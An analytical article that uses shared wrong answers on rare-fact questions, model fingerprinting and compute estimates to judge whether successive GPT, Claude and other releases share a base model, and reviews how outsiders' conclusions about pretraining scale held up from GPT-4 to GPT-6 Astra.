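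The doubled price is ambiguous evidence too. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 at half the standard rate to customers who can wait and at two and a half times the standard rate to customers who want priority, so the price of the same model varies fivefold. The total cost also depends on how many tokens a model writes. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found that GPT-5.5 cost only about 20% more to run than GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026). At double the price per token, that implies GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens.

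### Comparing wrong answers

Li's paper on IKP, the test of rare facts, also proposes a more direct way to compare two models, which is to check whether they give the same wrong answers. When a model hasn't learned the year a museum opened, it often gives a wrong one. Two unrelated models will seldom give the same wrong year, but two models with the same base may well do so, because both answers come from the same half-learned associations.

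Here is an invented example with five questions.

| Question | Right answer | Model X | Model Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum opened | 1931 | 1927 | 1927 | Same wrong answer |
| Bridge opened | 1964 | 1958 | 1971 | Different wrong answers |
| Town founded | 1886 | 1879 | 1880 | Different wrong answers |
| Journal founded | 1948 | 1948 | 1952 | Left out, X is right |
| Club founded | 1909 | Doesn't know | 1911 | Left out, X declined |

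Hallucination similarity is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two wrong answers agree. Here it is one in three, or 0.33. Li calculated it on the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 of IKP. For models from different companies, the average was 0.02 and the median was zero, counting only pairs with at least ten jointly missed questions. That average is close to the 2% agreement expected if two unrelated models each guessed evenly among 50 plausible years.

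Agreement on right answers is much less useful for detecting a shared base model. Li measured it by dividing the number of questions that both models got right by the number that at least one got right. Different companies trained GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the pair still scored 0.56 because strong models know many of the same facts.

He sorts pairs of models into three bands:

- At 0.30 or above, the models have a shared base, provided that their overlap in right answers is also at least 0.60.
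- From 0.10 to 0.30, they belong to one lineage, meaning that one probably descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor, through post-training, continued pretraining or distillation.
- Below 0.10, with at least ten jointly missed questions, he calls the newer model "retrained", because the two are no more alike than models from different companies.

Li set these limits by looking at the scores themselves. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which he takes to be the same base model with different settings, gave the same wrong answer to 23 of 41 questions.

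### Pairs with a known relationship

If the bands are right, models known to be related should score 0.10 or above. The table gives the results for seven such pairs, with the number of matches calculated from Li's rounded figures.

| Related models | Same wrong answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 7 of 21 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 5 of 22 | 0.23 |
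| Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's reasoning version of it | 4 of 35 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Nemotron-70B | 1 of 12 | 0.08 |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6 of 164 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Nemotron Super 49B | 1 of 29 | 0.03 |

The method works well for Opus 4.1. Nine questions are very few, but two unrelated models would almost never agree on eight of them. The method also connects the three DeepSeek models, though less firmly. Li describes V3 and V3.1 as a lineage in his text but labels them "independent" in his table, apparently because their right answers overlap by only 0.38 and he requires 0.50 for a lineage.

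The last four rows are a serious problem. They cover every publicly documented derivative in Li's check with at least ten jointly missed questions, and three of the four fall in the retrained band. A small number of questions can't explain the result for QwQ and DeepSeek's distilled model, which both come from Qwen2.5-32B but agreed on only 6 of 164 questions.

Li's explanation is that heavy post-training can keep a model's knowledge while changing how it words its wrong answers. Nemotron-70B and Llama 3.1 70B fit this explanation, since their right answers overlap by 0.81. So he recommends using hallucination similarity together with the measures of shared knowledge. That would link Nemotron-70B to Llama 3.1 70B, but it would not link the two Qwen models, whose right answers overlap by only 0.33. Low hallucination similarity is therefore weak evidence of a new base, particularly when the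 newer model has had a lot of reasoning training.

High similarity is better evidence, but it has exceptions too. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer to 5 of 12 questions, and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so on 8 of 21. Nobody thinks these models share a base. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so some odd results were to be expected, but at a 2% rate of agreement, even that many comparisons would be very unlikely to produce a match on 8 of 21. He suggests the companies may have used the same recent web pages or overlapping machine-written text.

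Two models from one company probably share more training text than that, which could produce high scores even if the company trained the bases separately. This didn't happen with the Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Google trained them separately, presumably on similar text, and they agreed on only 14 of 334 wrong answers. But small models may guess more randomly than large ones, so the problem could still occur with frontier models.

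### How much fifteen questions can show

Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both got 15 of the questions wrong, and never gave the same wrong answer. Li's similarity score for them is therefore 0.00, and he places the change from 4.6 to 4.7 in the retrained band.

Fifteen questions are a small sample of all those the two models might both get wrong. If their true rate of agreement is p, the probability of no matches in 15 is (1 − p)¹⁵. This falls to 5% when

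p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18.

The data are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 18% (one-sided 95% confidence), well inside the lineage band. Two models with a true rate of 10% would show no matches in 15 questions about a fifth of the time, and the upper limit would fall below 10% only after 29 questions without a match. A true rate of 30% is unlikely, since it would produce no matches in 15 questions only about once in 200 tries. So if Opus 4.7 has the same base as Opus 4.6, its post-training must have changed its guesses a good deal, as Nvidia's seems to have done to Llama's.

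The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is no clearer. Li also puts it in the retrained band, with 3 matches in 33, but the true rate could be as high as 22%.

"I don't know" answers are one reason the samples are so small, because they leave no wrong answer to compare. Recent Claude models often give them. Li proposes adding more questions from the hardest tiers. Telling the models to guess would also help and would take no extra work. With 200 jointly missed questions, a true rate of 2% would produce about 4 matches and a rate of 10% about 20, which are easy to tell apart. More questions would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't help with post-training that changes the guesses themselves.

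### Tests that need more than answers

Anyone who has the weights of both models can tell much more reliably. Two networks that started from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even after training on the same text, while a fine-tuned copy stays close to the model it was copied from. Comparing weights could therefore also distinguish continued pretraining from training from scratch. But outsiders can't see the weights of the disputed models.

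Token probabilities are the next best evidence. An outsider could give two models the same passages and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word, which contain far more information than a single answer. Post-training changes these probabilities too, as it did for Seed-OSS, so the outsider would need to know how much they usually differ between models with the same base. Companies also often restrict access to the probabilities.

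Several published tests work with less, but most of them don't check for a shared base model. Li reviews a test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, of whether two services are running the same model. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from both services and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance. By this test, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original weights. The test needs only text, but it can't show whether two models share a base, because any post-training makes them differ. The result still matters to anyone comparing fingerprints, because the model a service offers under a given name may not be quite the one its developer released.

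LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues (2025), also needs only a model's answers. According to Li, it identifies with more than 95% accuracy which of 42 known model versions a service is running, but it doesn't reveal which base model a new model was built on.

Other tests look for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The test by Shi and colleagues (2025) requires the suspected student's weights but only ordinary access to the suspected teacher. Another method looks at how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to particular experts, a pattern that a student can inherit. Li reports that this method detects distillation with more than 94% accuracy, and that a variant for closed models uses a stand-in network instead of the real routing choices. Even a perfect test for distillation would not show whether two models share a base, because a company can train a new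 base on an older model's answers.

Developers can also mark a model in advance. Nasery and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 hidden fingerprints into a single model, and these survived fine-tuning. Such fingerprints would let a company prove that somebody else's model came from its own. Outsiders can't use this method if the developer never marked the model or marked it in secret.

### Which GPT-5 releases had a new base

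The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* repeats its title's claim in the article but gives no quotation or source for it. If the claim is right, GPT-5 and the four numbered updates up to GPT-5.4 all used an existing base in some form.

OpenAI's published statements are less definite. The parts of its launch announcement on capabilities, serving and price don't mention a new base. The announcement describes GPT-5.5 as "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" two kinds of Nvidia system, but "trained" could refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model "a new class of intelligence" at a press briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and "a beginning point" in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), for *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on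 GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*. The phrase "foundational model" in the Kantrowitz article is the interviewer's, and it needn't mean a new base. Some online commentators recall Brockman describing GPT-5.5 elsewhere as a new pretraining run, so the press claim may have come from the company, but that account is second-hand.

Li's fingerprints seem to contradict press reports. He puts every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in the retrained band. The last column below gives the highest true rate compatible with each result, calculated as for Claude Opus.

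| Models | Same wrong answer | True rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 0 of 38 | 8% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0 of 22 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 1 of 11 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 | 0 of 23 | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | 4 of 48 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 69 | 18% |

The lineage band can't be ruled out for any pair of consecutive versions in the GPT-5 series. The last two rows show how easily the labels could change. Li interprets GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which have a similarity of 0.101, as one base with different post-training. One fewer match would have lowered the similarity to 0.087, and he would have had to call them retrained. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, which is statistically indistinguishable from either figure. If a similarity of about 0.10 is normal for two OpenAI models with the same base, the score for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is no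 evidence that OpenAI changed the base between them.

Continued pretraining could make both accounts true. Suppose OpenAI made GPT-5.2 by training an older base further on text up to August 2025. The base would not have been "fully retrained" from random weights, but after so much new text it might give different answers about thousands of rare facts, and its wrong answers would no longer match those of GPT-5.1. Li accepts that his method can't show whether a base was trained from scratch or substantially changed from an older one.

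Li's text groups Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 with releases that continue from an earlier base, but his table labels them retrained. The two models agreed on only 1 of 44 wrong answers. If the text is right about their history, continued training can erase almost all of the similarity in wrong answers.

This explanation fits the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 best, because the knowledge cut-off moved by eleven months. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same cut-off, so there is less reason to think OpenAI added much new text between them. Post-training alone could explain those low scores, as it probably does for Nemotron-70B.

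Some outside analysts have proposed a third history. They asked successive GPT models when well-known people had died, plotted accuracy by month of death, and looked for curves with the same dips. They also considered prices and cut-off dates. On their reading, the flagship models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 share one base, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 share a newer one, and GPT-5.5 has a third. If they are right, the press is wrong about GPT-5.2, and the retrained label is wrong for most of the other steps. Their history is also hard to reconcile with the 0 matches in 38 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, unless OpenAI changed the shared base a great deal between those two models.

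GPT-5.5 probably has a new base. Its cut-off is later, its price per token doubled, and its IKP score rose by as much as a fourfold increase in size would predict. Each of these could have another explanation, but it would be a coincidence if all those explanations applied at once. It is much less certain that GPT-5.5 was the first new base since GPT-4.5, because that depends on what OpenAI did for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

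Li's table of successive OpenAI models stops at GPT-5.4, so it doesn't test the claim about GPT-5.5. Anyone could calculate the similarity between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, since the models' answers are public. A high score would be strong evidence against a new base, but a low score would be only weak evidence for one, because models known to share a base often score low too.

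## What outsiders concluded about pretraining from GPT-4 to 2026, and how it held up

Outsiders have been drawing conclusions about unseen base models since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Developers have disclosed enough to check a few of those conclusions, but most size and compute figures are still estimates.

### The belief that pretraining had stalled

In late 2024, headlines said scaling was dead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies were reportedly no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs to keep expanding them. Finished models seemed to support this, because GPT-4 had been a huge advance on GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's later models improved in smaller steps.

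Vladimir Nesov, whose analysis of AI hardware informs *AI in 2025* (2025), argued that released models had hardly scaled pretraining since GPT-4. If so, their modest gains couldn't show whether scaling still worked. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports him, estimating that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates from their price and speed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet are between an eighth and a quarter of GPT-4's size.

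The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is fairly good, because two calculations agree. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Reports said GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Other reports said OpenAI used 25,000 A100 chips for three months at about a third of their top speed, which comes to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reports may share a source, however, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

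A shortage of chips helps explain why nobody had released a much larger model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 50 times GPT-4's compute, would take at least 200,000 GPUs. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, but it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

So outsiders had no good reason to conclude from released models that pretraining had stopped working. But Nesov's argument doesn't show that the reports from inside the companies were wrong. A company could have tried a large run, found the result disappointing and decided not to release it. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, which would mean that at least one large run fell short of its developer's hopes.

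### GPT-4.5 and the missing reasoning training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, calling it "the next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm". In this case outsiders knew the base model was large but had to work out what the extra pretraining had achieved. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-4's.

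The model was widely seen as a disappointment. It did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. Many people took this as confirmation that pretraining had stalled.

But o3-mini had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 did not, so that comparison couldn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Among models without reasoning training, GPT-4.5 did well, scoring 137.6 on the ECI, 8 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

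tmychow tried to work out what GPT-4.5 should have scored. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Since Meta had little time to improve its methods between them, the differences in their scores should come mostly from pretraining compute. tmychow fitted a trend to these models and extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

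The result is some evidence that larger pretraining runs still improved models, but it depends on extending Meta's trend to about six times the compute of its largest model and then applying it to another company's model. A more basic objection, from a reader's comment under the article, is that post-training had become more effective since GPT-4, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so it could account for some of GPT-4.5's score. The commenter thought it very hard to know without the base models.

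Outsiders could not have inferred the size of GPT-4.5's pretraining run from its scores alone. In March 2025, DeepSeek released an updated V3 that scored 137.1 on the ECI, half a point from GPT-4.5's score. Epoch AI is confident that this V3 took only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much. Neither was a reasoning model, although DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on a reasoning model's outputs.

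GPT-4.5 did have strengths expected of a large base model. *AI in 2025* reports that it made up noticeably fewer answers and that, nine months after its release, it was still among the top five models on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The review attributes its withdrawal to the cost of serving it, not to a failure of scaling. OpenAI released neither the base model nor a version with reasoning training, so nobody outside the company knows how well GPT-4.5 could perform.

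### GPT-5 and its smaller training run

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150.0 on the ECI, 12.4 points above GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. Epoch AI found large benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Both the name and the scores suggested a much larger pretraining run.

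Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In its later table of models, which is the source of the figures below, Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. The words in brackets show how confident Epoch is in each estimate.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (likely) | 125.8 |
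| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ (likely) | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (likely) | 149.7 |

An outsider who estimated GPT-5's compute from its score, using OpenAI's earlier models as a guide, would have arrived at about 120 times Epoch's estimate. GPT-4.5 scored 11.8 points more than GPT-4 with 18 times the compute, or 9.4 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 scored another 12.4 points higher, which at that rate would require 21 times GPT-4.5's compute, or 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

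The calculation fails because it extends a line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which assumes that OpenAI kept using the same kind of post-training. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which are post-trained differently, brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Epoch AI explains the saving with rough, illustrative figures. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would be enough. A developer could spend somewhat more than that and outperform GPT-4.5 while still using far less compute.

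Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would seem better still, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training on a larger model needs more experiments, each costing more, and many suitable training problems. OpenAI's rivals were releasing strong models, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

This case comes close to a natural experiment, but Epoch's compute figure is an outsider's estimate. The conclusion would hold even with a fairly large error, because the figure would have to be almost six times too low for GPT-5 to have used as much compute as GPT-4.5. The figure covers the final training run, including post-training, although Transformer reports it as pretraining compute. It leaves out experiments, and Epoch thinks OpenAI's total spending on developing GPT-5 was probably higher than on GPT-4.5.

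GPT-5 could also have benefited indirectly from GPT-4.5's pretraining. Epoch points out that a large model can write training data for a smaller one, and that it is unclear whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's. *AI in 2025* guesses that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 internally to write training data for later versions of GPT-4o. If OpenAI also did this for GPT-5, then GPT-5's smaller run would have depended on GPT-4.5's larger one.

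xAI's Grok 4 is a similar case. It probably took several times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower. Estimates of Grok 4's compute range from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried brute force, spending money where other companies had better algorithms.

### Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

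Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, persuaded some observers that pretraining had started to scale again. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.3 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ECI, and Opus 4.5 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.1.

Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, wrote at the launch of Gemini 3 Pro that both pretraining and post-training had improved, and that the pretraining gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. His claim contradicts the idea that better pretraining had stopped helping, at least at Google. It doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was larger, since better data or a better architecture can also improve pretraining. Vinyals also had an obvious interest in presenting his company's model well.

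The claims about size come from outsiders. Nesov considered these two the first models since GPT-4 that had plausibly both gained capability from a larger pretraining run and received up-to-date reasoning training. He guessed that each took 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. By Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 1.7 to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than GPT-4.5 used. If he is right, pretraining at roughly the scale that had disappointed people in February, with GPT-4.5, produced leading models in November once developers had added reasoning training. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for either model.

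Nesov based his guesses about the number of parameters on hardware. A model with 4 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte. The usual Nvidia server of the time linked eight chips with at most 1.4 terabytes of fast memory in total, while Google had systems that linked enough chips to hold 8 terabytes and Amazon had systems that could hold 6. He inferred that Google and Anthropic, with access to such systems, could serve models with several trillion parameters cheaply, and that OpenAI couldn't yet do so for all its users.

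This shows how large a model a company could practically serve, but the company may have chosen a smaller one. A company can also get around the limit by linking servers. One critic of Nesov's argument pointed out that DeepSeek spread its V3 model over at least 320 GPUs in 40 servers when generating text.

Nesov expected OpenAI to keep a smaller model as its flagship until the middle or end of 2026, although he thought it might offer a larger one sooner at a high price or with tight usage limits. GPT-5.5 came out in April at only twice GPT-5.4's price per token. If it is about four times larger, as Li's rare-fact scores suggest, OpenAI switched to a larger flagship a little sooner than he expected.

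The index can't confirm that Gemini 3 Pro had a larger base than its rivals. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days later and scored 153.8, against Gemini's 153.4. If Nesov was right that OpenAI's flagship was still much smaller, two models of very different sizes scored almost the same.

Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, is harder to use as evidence about pretraining. Anthropic gave access only to selected users, so most outsiders couldn't test its knowledge of rare facts or compare its wrong answers with those of earlier Claude models, and had to rely on published scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, Mythos scored 82% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%. These scores are compatible with Mythos having a base model the same size as GPT-5.5's, a much larger one, or a smaller one with more reinforcement learning.

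### The new base in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's releases from December 2025 to April 2026 are a better test, because the company described only the last one, GPT-5.5, as having a new base. *GPT 6*, a page that collects reports about OpenAI's models, quotes Greg Brockman as calling the model, then code-named Spud, "a new base" and "a new pre-train" on April 2, three weeks before its launch. His statement is clearer than OpenAI's launch announcement and supports the press claim that GPT-5.5 had a new base, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.1 to 5.4 shared a base.

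An outsider looking only at the ECI would not have noticed anything unusual about GPT-5.5. These are Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Release | ECI | Range of uncertainty | Rise from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 153.75 | 151.2 to 160.3 | |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 156.22 | 153.7 to 163.8 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 158.63 | 156.4 to 165.9 | 2.41 |

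The two rises are nearly equal, but the ranges overlap so much that the real rises could differ considerably. The Pro versions also rose by similar amounts, 3.2 and 3.4 points. The first step took 84 days and the second, with the new base, took 49, so the index rose faster in the second step, at about 1.5 points a month instead of 0.9. But a company chooses its release dates for many reasons, and GPT-5.2 had gained 3.9 points on GPT-5.1 in only 28 days.

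Li's test of rare facts gives a very different picture. The table below starts from the original GPT-5.

| Step | Change in ECI | Change in rare-fact score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | +6.2 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +2.4 | +10.3 |

The two scales differ, so their points aren't equivalent, but the two measures rose mostly at different times. Most of the index's rise came while knowledge of rare facts stayed level or fell. That knowledge rose mostly with the base that OpenAI announced as new. One would expect this pattern if post-training caused most of the earlier gains and a larger base caused the later one.

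The result favours the view that stored facts are the best guide to an unseen base model, but it is only one case. The test also wasn't blind, because Brockman had mentioned the new base before Li measured GPT-5.5. A change in how often the models decline to answer could account for some of the 10.3 points.

Even if the base is new, a sceptic could ask why it added so little to the ECI. Larger pretraining runs may no longer help much with the maths and coding that dominate the index, or OpenAI may not yet have post-trained the new base as thoroughly as the old one. Some early users believed the second explanation, because they found GPT-5.5 stronger in its basic abilities but less polished than GPT-5.4. They expected the next version to make better use of the new base. The two explanations have opposite implications for the next pretraining run, and we can't tell from the scores which is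 right.

### GPT-6 Astra and other recent models

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but does not give its size or training compute, or say whether its base model is new. Artificial Analysis also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count.

The name doesn't settle the question. *GPT 6* quotes a pre-launch press report that said OpenAI had not decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or treat it as another GPT-5 model, such as GPT-5.7. A whole-number step in the name no longer means a hundredfold increase in compute, and it may not indicate anything about the base model.

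Astra's knowledge cut-off is April 2026, several months after GPT-5.5's. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. As with earlier releases, the later cut-off and higher price are consistent with a new base model but don't prove that there is one.

Astra appears to be a bigger advance on some benchmarks than on others. These are some of the scores OpenAI published for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

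| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

A reader could infer a huge new pretraining run from the first two rows and none from the last two. GPQA Diamond has little room left for improvement, so its small rise is uninformative. The largest gains came in work that uses software over many steps. OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments, and such training could raise those scores without any change to the base model.

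In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that companies couldn't keep expanding post-training alone. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a budget of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months and match what GPT-4.5's pretraining may have cost. After that, any large increase in post-training would need a large increase in total compute.

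The only public figure that bears on this prediction comes from a press report, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which says Astra was the first model OpenAI trained with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that, 100,000 chips do 10²⁰ operations a second and would pass GPT-4.5's estimated compute in 44 days. A run of ordinary length would therefore bear out Epoch's prediction, but the report doesn't give the run's length or how much of the compute went into pretraining.

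InfoCity also reports that earlier models played a substantial role in Astra's training. If those models wrote some of its training text, part of what Astra learned in pretraining could come from their post-training. Even OpenAI would then find it harder to separate the effects of Astra's pretraining from those of post-training.

Nesov also used his hardware argument to forecast how large this generation of models could be. According to *AI in 2025*, he expected that the next big jump, to about 30 trillion parameters, would not be possible on Nvidia's chips until late 2028, though it might be possible on Google's in late 2026. Outsiders can't check this forecast against Astra without knowing its size.

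Other recent closed models are no easier to judge. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 161.0 on the ECI, 2.7 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 12 days earlier. The rise is about the same as each of the last two OpenAI steps, though the different name might suggest a new base. Epoch AI's table has a compute figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, but not for either Claude model.
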